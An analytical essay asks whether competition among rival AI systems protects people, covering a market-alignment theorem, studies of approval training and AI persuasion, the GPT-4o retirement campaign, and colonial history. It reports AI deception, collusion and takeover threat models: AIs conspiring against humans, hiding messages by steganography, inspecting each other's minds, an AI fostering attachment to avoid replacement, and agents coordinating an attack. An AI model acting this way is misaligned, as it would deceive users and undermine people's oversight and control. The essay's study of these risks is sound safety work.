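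If the third company has no AI, the average of the other two companies' payoffs is a drug's quality plus 0.15 for either of their own drugs, and just the quality for the third company's drug. The best choice of *c* splits the 0.15 difference evenly, which leaves an ε of 0.075. The theorem requires that the weights exist, but nobody has to know them.

### Why keeping quiet doesn't pay

Each Bob first commits to a fixed way of answering, much as a company does when it deploys a finished model. Alice sees how the Bobs behave, talks to them and then acts. The theorem is about Nash equilibria, in which no Bob could do better by changing only his own behaviour.

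Suppose the Bobs are in equilibrium. Any one of them could switch to answering as a perfectly aligned AI would. Alice could then listen only to him and get at least *V*, her payoff from a perfectly aligned AI. But in equilibrium, the switch can't make that Bob better off.

The same goes for every other Bob, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't be higher after a switch than it was before. That average is nearly the same thing as Alice's own payoff. So her payoff can't be much higher after a switch either, which means she must already have been doing nearly as well as she would with an aligned AI. The average can be off by ε before the switch and by another ε after it, so in any equilibrium

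Alice's payoff ≥ *V* − 2ε.

If an aligned AI would give her 0.9 and ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.8.

The Bobs' payoffs can be averaged together only if a switch has the same result whichever Bob makes it. Collina and colleagues show that this holds if a fully helpful AI could tell Alice enough to identify her best action, since she would then take that action no matter who had told her.

The example of the doctor with only two AIs shows where the 2ε comes from. Suppose both sponsored drugs have a quality of 0.5 and the doctor, who knows of no better drug, prescribes each half the time. Each AI then gets 0.5 plus half of 0.3, or 0.65. If either AI told her about a superior third drug, she would switch to it, and the AI would get only that drug's quality. So both AIs keep quiet unless the third drug's quality is above 0.65, and the doctor can lose up to 0.15, which is 2ε.

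Consulting several biased AIs isn't enough if each ignores the others. The paper demonstrates this with a judge who thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. One AI acts as prosecutor and the other as defence lawyer, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each prepares its case as though it were the only adviser, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. When it vouches for someone, the judge considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and the example assumes she then acquits. She frees half of the guilty and gets a third of all verdicts wrong, even though market alignment holds perfectly. A prosecutor that knew what the defence was doing would gain by telling her who was guilty.

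### Picking one AI after a trial

In another version, Alice tries out every Bob, works out how well she would do on average with each, and signs up with the best one. The same bound of *V* − 2ε applies, but this version doesn't require that a helpful AI could identify her best action. If she were doing worse than the bound, any Bob who switched to full helpfulness would win the contract, so the result would be the same whichever Bob switched.

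This is closer to kingmaking, because Alice's support decides which AI wins. But the losing Bobs still have a stake in what she does. A drug company's AI, for example, gains if she prescribes its drug even after signing up with a competitor. The paper also covers an Alice who sometimes makes mistakes but picks better actions more often than worse ones. She does slightly worse, and the gap shrinks as her choices become more reliable, but the proof needs further assumptions about how her information relates to the Bobs'.

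### Do the biases cancel?

Collina and colleagues tested market alignment on three datasets. For each, they looked for the weighted combination of AI judgements closest to a target and compared it with the best single AI.

ETHICS is a collection of short moral scenarios. The researchers told GPT-4.1 mini to score 1,000 of them as an everyday person relying on gut feeling, and used those scores as Alice's. The Bobs were the same model given 100 different wordings of the instructions. The best weighted average of all 100 had about 52% less error than the best single Bob. For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, Alice's scores were the average ratings of real viewers, and the error fell by about 71%. For OpinionQA, which uses Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion, Alice was one real respondent at a time and the Bobs were nine language models. A weighted combination again matched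 people better than the best single model.

These results support the basic idea, but they don't show that the theorem's condition holds. The experiments measured average squared error, but ε limits the worst mismatch, so a combination could match Alice on most films and still be far off on a few. A plain average of the Bobs did worse than the best single Bob on films, which suggests that many of their errors were in the same direction. In the ETHICS test, Alice and all the Bobs were the same underlying model, so the test couldn't reveal any bias that language models share and humans lack.

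The paper also shows that, with enough AIs, market alignment will probably hold if every developer aims for Alice's goals but makes random errors. For 10 actions and 10 possible states of the world, its formula guarantees an ε of 0.1 or less with 95% probability once there are 415 AIs. Fewer might well be enough, since the formula covers the worst case. But the errors have to be independent, which is as doubtful here as in the argument about friendly AIs.

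In a last set of tests, the researchers calculated the equilibria of small, mostly invented markets with up to six Bobs. Alice always did at least as well as the bound predicts and usually better, and in most cases adding a second Bob helped her considerably. The results support the math and suggest that even a little competition can help, but no language models competed in these tests, so they don't show that real AI systems would behave this way.

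### What Alice has to be able to do

The theorem makes strong assumptions about Alice. She has to know how each Bob would answer her and draw the right conclusions from what he says. If she is picking only one Bob, she also has to measure how well she would do with each. A doctor could perhaps measure this for a common illness by comparing a few hundred patients. A government choosing between two AIs' plans for its power grid gets one attempt and may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

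The proof also requires the Bobs to act separately. It relies on each of them speaking up whenever they would benefit, so it would fail if they could agree to withhold something and punish any Bob who broke the agreement. Whether rival AIs would collude like this depends on how they deal with each other.

Another assumption is that a Bob's payoff depends only on Alice's action and the state of the world. This fails if a company earns a subscription fee whenever Alice picks its model, because it then also gains from being picked. If Alice can measure what she gets, the fee helps her, because even a company with no interest in her decision would try to serve her well. If she can't, the company gains from whatever makes her choose it, whether or not it helps her.

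Finally, biases that all the AIs share don't cancel. Suppose each of the three drug-company AIs also gains 0.2 whenever the doctor lets it prescribe without her approval. No set of weights removes that 0.2, so ε is at least 0.1, and the theorem allows her to lose up to 0.2 even with every drug maker in the market. A and B, the hypothetical future AIs, could easily share a bias too. They might disagree about which of them should get the land and electricity but both prefer people to have less control over either. Adding more AIs wouldn't solve the problem unless some of them wanted people to keep that control.

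### Competing for an audience that can't check

In the theorem, competition helps a user who can assess the advice she gets. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when the audience sees only the messages. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay true to the source material.

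For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all 20 from short character sketches, one of which described Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method taught the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. The other also taught it to predict what the audience would say about the messages. Because the same model wrote both messages, the experiment tested training for approval rather than competition between rival AIs. Companies that compete for users have a reason to train their models this way.

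GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages for misconduct. According to El and Zou's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These percentages look more alarming than the underlying rates. The 7.5% means the audience preferred the trained model's post to the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, not that it got 7.5% more likes. The increases in misconduct are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. For sales and elections, the summary also pairs a gain from one training run with a rise in misconduct from another. The table pairs figures from the same run and covers the method that also learned from the audience's comments.

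| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Type of misconduct | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
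| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about one post in 60 to about one in 21. "Disinformation" here means any figure that wasn't in the source. After training, for example, one post put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta at 80, when the article said at least 78. Qwen also produced roughly four more misleading sales pitches out of 1,024.

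Misconduct also fell in some cases, such as Llama inventing fewer figures on social media after training with either method. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18% on average, although some of the rises in misrepresentation could be noise. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. Training for approval seems to make campaign language more populist fairly consistently, but its effect on invented facts depends on the audience.

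El and Zou also checked one result with real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and the other after, and asked which made them more likely to buy the product. The participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

The trained pitches appealed to real buyers, but that doesn't mean people preferred the false ones. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, that would explain less than 0.2 points of a gain of about 6. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, unless the checker missed a lot of deception. On this evidence, the deception looks like a side effect of training for approval rather than the main way to win it.

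### When a lie pays

The two results are compatible because the audiences choose by different criteria. Alice picks a Bob based on how well she will do with him, so a Bob can win her over by becoming more honest. The simulated shoppers in El and Zou's experiment chose based on how a paragraph sounded. They never received the product or saw the description the model had worked from, so they could not tell whether a pitch was honest.

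Suppose a false claim gains an AI *g* if nobody checks it and costs the AI *L* if somebody does. If people check with probability *p*, lying pays when

*p* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*).

If the penalty for being caught is nine times the gain from a lie, people only have to check slightly more than one claim in ten to make lying a losing strategy. If the penalty is no larger than the gain, they have to check more than half. In El and Zou's training, no claims were checked (*p* = 0), so a lie that pleased the audience carried no penalty. Alice doesn't check individual claims, but her knowledge of how each Bob's advice turns out on average has the same effect.

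Competition can encourage or discourage lying. If an AI can win more customers from its rivals, *g* is larger and lying is more tempting. But B also has a reason to expose A's false claims, which raises *p* if people can tell that B is right. El and Zou expect that real users might be harder to fool than their simulated ones, because people can use outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

### How well do people spot false claims?

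The best recent evidence suggests that people don't resist AI persuasion well, at least during a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of experiments with nearly 7,000 participants, in which AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

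The AI's advantage appears to come from how much it can say. It answered almost instantly in messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers made an AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

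Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. A company that trained its model on users' ratings of how much they had learned could therefore end up rewarding invented facts as much as real ones.

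The effects also extended to donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p.

But most of the change in opinion didn't last. At a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. An AI could do a lot with one conversation if the vote were the next day, but it would have to keep talking to people to maintain their support.

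The experiments don't show what happens when two AIs argue opposite sides to the same person, because each conversation had only one persuader. Rivals might cancel each other out, or correct each other's false claims, as in the theorem. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides in a contest use the most persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Voters would hear two very able advocates, but the suppliers would still shape their choice. The researchers also suggest that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, but that would depend on its accuracy, which varied widely between models.

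### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In one sizeable case, users campaigned for a particular AI model, although the rival was its successor from the same company. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work and other uses elsewhere, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

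The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, citing low use. The Decoder reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day. The share was probably higher among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Still, OpenAI evidently didn't expect to lose much by dropping it.

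A petition to save GPT-4o gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long the model would last and of giving too little notice. OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT on the planned date. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that programmers could still use it through the company's API, a service for connecting other software to its models. Some users tried to build their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

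Users had some leverage in August 2025, when angry paying customers made OpenAI reverse its decision to withdraw a model. But they had no binding agreement with the company and no way to bargain collectively. Once fewer people were using the model, OpenAI could withdraw it again with two weeks' notice.

It is harder to say whether the campaigners would have been better off if they had won. In a post quoted by Briefly, OpenAI itself had described GPT-4o's replies in 2025 as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Training for approval might produce roughly that kind of reply if people rate flattery highly. But the campaigners may also have had good reasons for wanting the model back. S. Xu and a co-author (2026), writing for an advocacy site, counted the reasons in users' posts and found that 36% described a trusted relationship with the model, while 18% said that replacements hadn't worked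 for them. Those posts came from people who already wanted GPT-4o back, so they show why the campaigners cared about it, but not whether its advice was good.

Users had grown attached to the way GPT-4o talked, and thousands of them opposed its withdrawal. GPT-4o didn't need goals of its own to attract this support, but a future AI that had them could encourage the same attachment deliberately, to make itself harder to replace. People might then back the AI they found most pleasant to talk to, even if a rival would serve them better.

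## Would rival AI systems deal with each other instead?

Courting people makes sense for an AI only if it can't do better by dealing with its rival. In the earlier auction for human backing, the hypothetical future AIs A and B would both have done better if neither had bought any, but either could gain by secretly paying people. So whether A and B court people may depend on how well they can enforce agreements with each other and whether people can offer one of them a better deal.

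### A tribe between two nations

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis imagines a pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations are old enemies but have no particular grudge against the tribe. A clever member of the tribe, who knows where the resources are, decides to play kingmaker. She visits both sides, passes on some of what each tells her, and then offers to help one trap the other in exchange for protection.

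The offer is sensible, and the nation takes it home to consider. But before its envoys next see the tribe, they meet the enemy several times to argue about territory and trade. At one meeting they hint that the tribe isn't fond of the enemy, which wins them a small point. The enemy becomes more suspicious, so the trap is less likely to work and the tribe's offer is worth less. After a few more hints, everyone knows what the tribe is planning, and the enemy makes a counter-offer that the tribe can't match.

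Suppose the trap is worth 20 to the nation and the tribe wants 5 for its help, so accepting would leave the nation 15 ahead. Each hint wins a concession worth 4 from the enemy but reduces the trap's value by 3. After five hints, the nation has 20 in concessions, more than the 15 it would have gained by accepting, and the trap is worth only the 5 the tribe is asking. The tribe gets nothing, although its offer earned the concessions. If each hint won only 2, the nation would do better to keep quiet and take the deal.

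Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful have "broader-bandwidth" communication with each other than with the weak. Parties who meet more often have more chances to defend their interests, so the terms come to favour them, even if they hate each other. Oligarchs who fear one another still exploit the same population. If A and B could exchange a thousand proposals while a human committee read one, people would be in the tribe's position.

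One objection made in reply to the essay is that rival colonisers mostly fought each other, and that it mattered which of them a tribe joined. Fast communication also doesn't remove a real conflict of interest. European governments exchanged telegrams constantly in July 1914 and went to war anyway. A and B might discover within seconds that they want the same power station and that neither will give way.

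### Who can talk to whom

The Myerson value measures a party's power when only some of the parties can bargain with each other. *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable* (Feinberg, 1998) describes it as the Shapley value of the game that the links between parties create. For a vote, this means counting orderings as before, except that a coalition wins only if enough of its members are connected, directly or through other members.

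Suppose A, B and people have one vote each, and any two of them can win by agreeing. If they join a coalition one at a time, each one's power is the share of the six possible orders in which it is pivotal, meaning that its arrival completes a winning coalition. If everyone can talk to everyone, each has a power of 1/3. If A and B can communicate only through people, they can't reach an agreement until people join them. People are then pivotal whenever they arrive second or third, which is four of the six orders, so their power is 2/3. If A is the go-between instead, and people can reach only A, people are pivotal only when A arrives first and they arrive second, so their power falls to 1/6.

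| Who can talk | A's power | B's power | People's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three with each other | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B only through people | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| People and B only through A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A and B with each other, people with neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and people with each other, B with neither | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Nobody's vote changes from row to row, but people's power ranges from nothing to 2/3. Their power is greatest when A and B depend on them to carry messages between the two. A and B would each double their power by opening a direct line, so both have a reason to open one. People would then lose half their power, and they would lose all of it if the AIs also stopped answering them.

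Adding a useful third party to the talks can also make the first two worse off. *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 2003) gives an example in which one player alone earns nothing, any two can earn 60 together, and all three can earn 72. If two meet while the third is away, they'll quickly agree to take 30 each. Inviting the third would raise the total, but all three would then be in the same position and could expect only 24 each. The first two could try to offer the third 4 and keep 34 each. Aumann and Myerson think the two wouldn't risk it, because once the third player joins the negotiations, "anything can happen".

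Suppose the first two are A and B, and only A opens a line to people. By the Myerson value, A's share rises from 30 to 44, while B and people get 14 each. But B can then open its own line to people, which brings all three shares to 24, less than the 30 A started with. If A foresees this, it won't open a line to people in the first place. With these numbers, both AIs would gain from inviting people only if people raised the total from 60 to more than 90.

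The same logic would protect people if they made a deal first, since A and people could take 30 each and leave B out. In the example, whichever pair meets first has the advantage, and people are in contact with an AI from the day they build it, perhaps long before it can reach a rival. If A already has a reliable agreement with people when it meets B, it may not want to renegotiate.

Feinberg found that parties may also refuse to talk directly, even when a new link would help both of them at first. He describes a parliament with eight parties and 19 seats, 12 of which are needed to govern. Some pairs of parties will cooperate only through others, just as a left-wing and a right-wing party might join a government only if a centre party is in it. These pairs refuse direct links because each new link would lead to others that eventually cost one of the two parties power. This gives one party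 with a single seat, which can talk to everyone, about 6.4% of the power, compared with 5.2% if all the parties could talk to each other.

People might hope for a similar position among many rival AIs. It wouldn't work with only A, B and people, because once the two AIs were linked, they would have no further links to worry about. Even in Feinberg's parliament, the small party has only a modest advantage.

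### Agreements that people can't join

Many arguments that AIs would conspire against people rely on abilities more exotic than fast negotiation. Ruthenis finds these arguments plausible but doesn't think the conclusion depends on them.

One idea is that A and B could cooperate without communicating. There are fewer ways to reason well than to reason badly, so as AIs improve, they may come to think more alike. A could then predict B by examining its own reasoning. If A decides to conspire against people and share the gains fairly, it can expect B to decide the same. Ruthenis compares this to two suspects who know each other so well that they give the police matching alibis without planning them. A third suspect, whom they barely know, tells a different story, so the police catch him. People would be in the third suspect's position because they could neither predict the AIs nor be predicted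 by them.

The argument's step from similar reasoning to similar choices is rather quick. Two excellent chess players can agree about a position and still want opposite results. A and B would also have to settle on the same division of the land and electricity without discussing it, though each would prefer one that favoured itself. An even split is an obvious choice if they are equally strong, but much less obvious if one is slightly stronger and neither knows by how much.

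Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it, emphasize inspection more. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs might examine each other's minds to check that a promise was honest. If their minds were too hard to read, they could redesign themselves to be easier to check. That would deal with cheating in the auction, since B could see whether A planned to pay people secretly. But B would also have to know that the mind it inspected was the one running A's computers, and that A hadn't hidden another copy.

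A and B could also build a successor, a third AI whose goals were a weighted combination of their own, and hand it all their resources. Suppose they are competing for a prize worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of it, and each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40 from war, and 50 from a successor that divides the prize equally. Once the successor is in charge, neither AI has the means to break the agreement. The risk comes while they are building it, because each would be tempted to sabotage the work in its own favour. Ruthenis acknowledges this in a footnote, but thinks AIs would manage at least as well as humans do with international treaties.

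Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people couldn't take part in a deal like this, because they could neither design a trustworthy successor themselves nor tell which of the AIs' designs would cheat them. If A and B said that a design gave human interests a third of the weight, people would have to take their word for it. The AIs would also have little reason to be generous, since an equal share for people would reduce each AI's share from a half to a third. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect each other's property without respecting people's. They don't treat any of this as certain, and they call it a hard question whether several comparable AIs will exist at all.

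People could try to stop the AIs from communicating, but A and B might use steganography, hiding messages in unusual phrasing or odd programming habits that only another AI would notice. People could reward a third AI for reporting hidden messages, but Ruthenis replies that the first message it finds might persuade it to join the conspiracy.

### Why not side with people?

None of this explains why an AI would prefer the conspiracy to a good offer from people. AI researchers argued about this in July 2025, after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In the scenario's darker ending, American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other and take over the world. Buterin doubted that the AIs could defeat humanity so easily, partly because people would have good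 defensive technology. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the piece with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and others replied underneath.

Lukas Finnveden argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF objected that one of three AIs might instead use humanity's resources to defeat the other two, and receive 80% of everything rather than the third it would get by conspiring with them. If the conspiracy was certain to succeed, the AI would gain on average by siding with people as long as their joint chance of winning was above about 42%. If the conspiracy might fail, the AI could accept worse odds.

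Ruthenis replied that people couldn't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they couldn't verify or enforce it. The AI would betray them once it had won, and it would rig any tools it gave them for checking its honesty. This is the commitment problem again, and it is a serious objection to GideonF's proposal.

Tom Davidson suggested a different kind of deal, in which an AI informs on the others. If even one misaligned faction sides with people, it can expose the rest. The AI hands over the evidence first, and people reward it afterwards. People don't need to trust it with overwhelming power, which weakens Ruthenis's objection, but the informer has to trust them to keep their side of the deal. If 20 AIs were in on a plot and each had an independent 5% chance of informing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for friendly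 AIs. Abram Demski expected in the same thread that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems alike, in which case perhaps none would inform.

Davidson also thought people might be better than AIs at making credible promises. People have courts and laws that they intend to keep using, whereas a conspiring AI has shown its partners that it is willing to lie and break the law to gain power. He compared the AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after weakening the rule of law. Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises. They could try to ensure that each still had some bargaining power after the takeover, for example by each keeping control of something the others needed. He said he would think a joint takeover meaningfully less likely if someone showed that this was very difficult.

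The two also disagreed about communication. Davidson argued that AIs would communicate with each other at best as well as with people, which seems doubtful if they can exchange messages far faster than anyone can read. But an AI needs very few words to report a plot and ask for a reward, so Ruthenis's argument about bandwidth applies better to long negotiations over territory than to informing.

How much people would have to offer an AI depends on what it wants. Davidson noted that if extra resources are worth less and less to it, people needn't offer a large share of the future. Suppose an AI can either accept a guaranteed 10% of all resources from people or join the conspiracy, which would give it a third if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An AI that values every unit equally will take the guaranteed share only if the conspiracy has less than a 30% chance of success. If it values resources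 by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good, it will take the guaranteed share if that chance is below about 55%.

Finnveden doubted that people would make such offers. He put the chance at less than half, even supposing that a credible promise of a large share would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to find useful deals, while people might not be, but pointed out that a few people could make an offer without everyone else agreeing to it. That would be enough for an AI that was happy with a large bitcoin wallet, but not for one that wanted legal rights, which a handful of people can't easily guarantee.

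People might also not understand the evidence. Davidson's example, an AI that had tried to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, is fairly easy to recognise as suspicious. Finnveden was more worried about later systems, whose technical arguments might be too hard for people to judge. Davidson suggested that conspirators might stick to plots too complicated for an informer to explain, but that this would rule out many of their simpler options. The threat of informers could therefore be useful even if none ever informed.

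The case for an AI to side with people seems strongest while AIs are only moderately more capable than humans, because people can still check an informer's evidence and the other AIs can't be sure of winning. Reward schemes set up at that stage might make conspiracies harder to form. If people wait until they can't tell which faction is lying, a large reward may encourage false accusations.

### What today's systems do

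Some deployed systems keep no memory between tasks, which would make it hard for them to maintain a conspiracy. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay describes an AI that checks a treatment plan for an intensive-care patient and, milliseconds later, assesses whether a building is structurally sound. It receives only the information it needs for each job and isn't told who sent the job or whether anyone is watching. It keeps no memory of the job afterwards, so it couldn't return a favour later. The commenter argues that this makes collusion much harder, but doesn't claim that it is foolproof.

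This protection depends on how people choose to use AI. An agent that works for hours on a software project needs to keep notes and often has to exchange files with other agents, which gives it more chances to coordinate with them. The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated an attack on another company in July 2026. However, these agents all came from one developer and weren't rivals.

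AI systems might also favour each other without conspiring. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose consumer products, academic papers and films from descriptions written by either a person or a language model. The models tended to choose the items with machine-written descriptions, and did so more often than human judges. An AI purchasing assistant with this bias could disadvantage human sellers without having that goal.

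That doesn't necessarily mean that A would favour B. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models screening job applications preferred CVs they had written themselves to ones written by people or by other models. If this carried over to negotiations, A might be biased against B's proposals as well as people's. People could easily get around a bias about style by having A's own model write their offers to A, but this would be a poor remedy if they needed A's help to understand what they were offering.

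The evidence on prices is closer to the auction for human support, because the sellers are competing with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), AI agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. Each agent could see past prices and was told to make money for its own firm. Nobody told them to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, which is called tacit collusion. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above that level the prices went.

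Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn 18 a day, but once the other noticed, a price war would leave both with 4. Undercutting therefore gains 8 for each day it goes unnoticed and loses 6 for each day of the war. If the rival reacts the next day, even a two-day war makes undercutting unprofitable, but if the rival takes a week to notice, the war would have to last at least ten days. Sellers that constantly watch each other's prices can therefore keep them high without communicating, and customers lose even though the sellers' interests conflict.

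GPT-4 is now an old model, and two copies of one model may anticipate each other more easily than systems from different companies would. The larger difficulty is that tacit collusion depends on a rival being able to retaliate later. Two AI companies competing for customers can retaliate against each other, so they might well learn to offer people less. But if A and B are in a final contest for control of the world's resources, the loser may have no chance to retaliate. A promise to leave people out of such a contest would need a stronger guarantee than the threat of retaliation, such as a jointly built successor. Without one, either AI might still find it worthwhile to buy human support.

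## How did weaker parties fare when rival powers courted them?

Rival empires and superpowers have often courted weaker peoples and states. Those cases offer some evidence of what bids for human support from rival AI systems might be worth in practice and how long they might last.

### Between France and Britain

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations living south of Lake Ontario, between French Canada and the English colony of New York. In 1684 the governor of New France marched on them with nearly 1,000 French soldiers. Illness and hunger stopped his army, so he held a conference and threatened a joint French and English attack. The governor of New York had forbidden the confederacy to negotiate with the French. According to *Iroquoia*, a history of the confederacy, an Onondaga leader named Otreouti answered that his people depended on neither governor and would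 trade where they saw fit.

The joint attack never came, but the French destroyed several villages on their own over the next twelve years. In 1701 the confederacy made terms with both empires. It promised the French that it would stay neutral in any war between England and France and allow a French settlement at Detroit, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Peace of Montreal 1701*. It also placed its beaver-hunting grounds, roughly 800 miles by 400, under English protection, on the understanding that its people could hunt there forever. More than forty years of relative peace followed.

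During those years both empires offered benefits in return for access. English goods were cheaper and better, while the French offered presents, priests and blacksmiths, who were in demand for mending guns and tools. When a New York agent asked the Seneca in 1716 for permission to open a trading post, he found five French traders and a smith already at the site, but the Seneca let him in too. That summer some Seneca men offered the French exclusive trade if the terms were good enough, such as a blanket for two elk skins and a gun for three.

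The Onondaga came closest to making rival powers bid against each other. In the spring of 1711, after the French gave them a large present of weapons and ammunition, some of their leaders let the French build a trading house and chapel near the main village. A few weeks later, Peter Schuyler arrived from Albany with an armed party to complain. The leaders replied that English gunpowder cost too much. Schuyler gave a present of his own, and other leaders allowed him to tear down the French building. When New York proposed an English fort the next year, the Onondaga refused. They had received presents from both sides and kept European forts off their land until the mid-1720s.

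*Iroquoia* describes uneven gains. The nations competed with each other for traders, and some leaders exaggerated the drinking and violence in neighbouring villages to keep visitors from travelling further. The Mohawk, who lived nearest to Albany and had lost many people to disease and war, gave up neutrality and joined two failed English expeditions against Canada. They then asked for an English fort because they feared French revenge. The fort protected them but also encouraged settlers to move up the valley. The Mohawk had few furs left to trade, so they began to trade land while the rivalry was still at its height.

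Further west, the French had a more personal arrangement with the Algonquian-speaking nations. The historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* describes how these nations expected the French governor to behave like a father, giving gifts and settling quarrels. The title refers to a region where neither side could impose its will, so each had to accommodate the other's customs.

### After the French left

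After decades of neutrality, the Haudenosaunee sided with the English in the Seven Years' War, as World History Commons' *Analyzing Treaties between the Iroquois Confederacy and the English Colonies* recounts. They helped to end the Anglo-French rivalry that had served them so well, which shows how a kingmaker may lose its leverage by helping one side win.

By 1760–61, with the French threat gone, British officials no longer felt they had to accommodate Indigenous wishes, according to the Government of Canada's *In Defence of their Homelands*. Settlers moved onto land they had been too frightened to enter. White wrote that the British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, had "the moral vision of a shopkeeper", in a passage quoted in Perlego's *Pontiac's War*. To save money, Amherst ended the custom of giving presents, and he calculated that a shortage of ammunition would keep the western nations quiet.

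Amherst had miscalculated, and in 1763 an alliance of nations attacked the British posts around the Great Lakes and took all but three of them. Raids killed up to 2,000 settlers. White (2012) judges in *Pontiac and the restoration of the middle ground* that British reinforcements stalled the rising but did not crush it. The British brought back the presents and issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763, which barred settlers from a designated Indian Territory.

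The nations lost their privileges when France left, then recovered many of them by force, without a European rival to help. Historians disagree about how much of their earlier power had come from the rivalry. *Contact and Dispossession* (Tran, 2020) reviews a history by David Andrew Nichols, who thinks the Great Lakes nations had the upper hand over Europeans until about 1795 and were at their strongest in 1763. The events of 1760 to 1763 suggest that both the rivalry and the nations' own strength mattered. Amherst would probably not have stopped the presents if the French had still been there to offer their own, but the nations could not have made him regret it without military strength.

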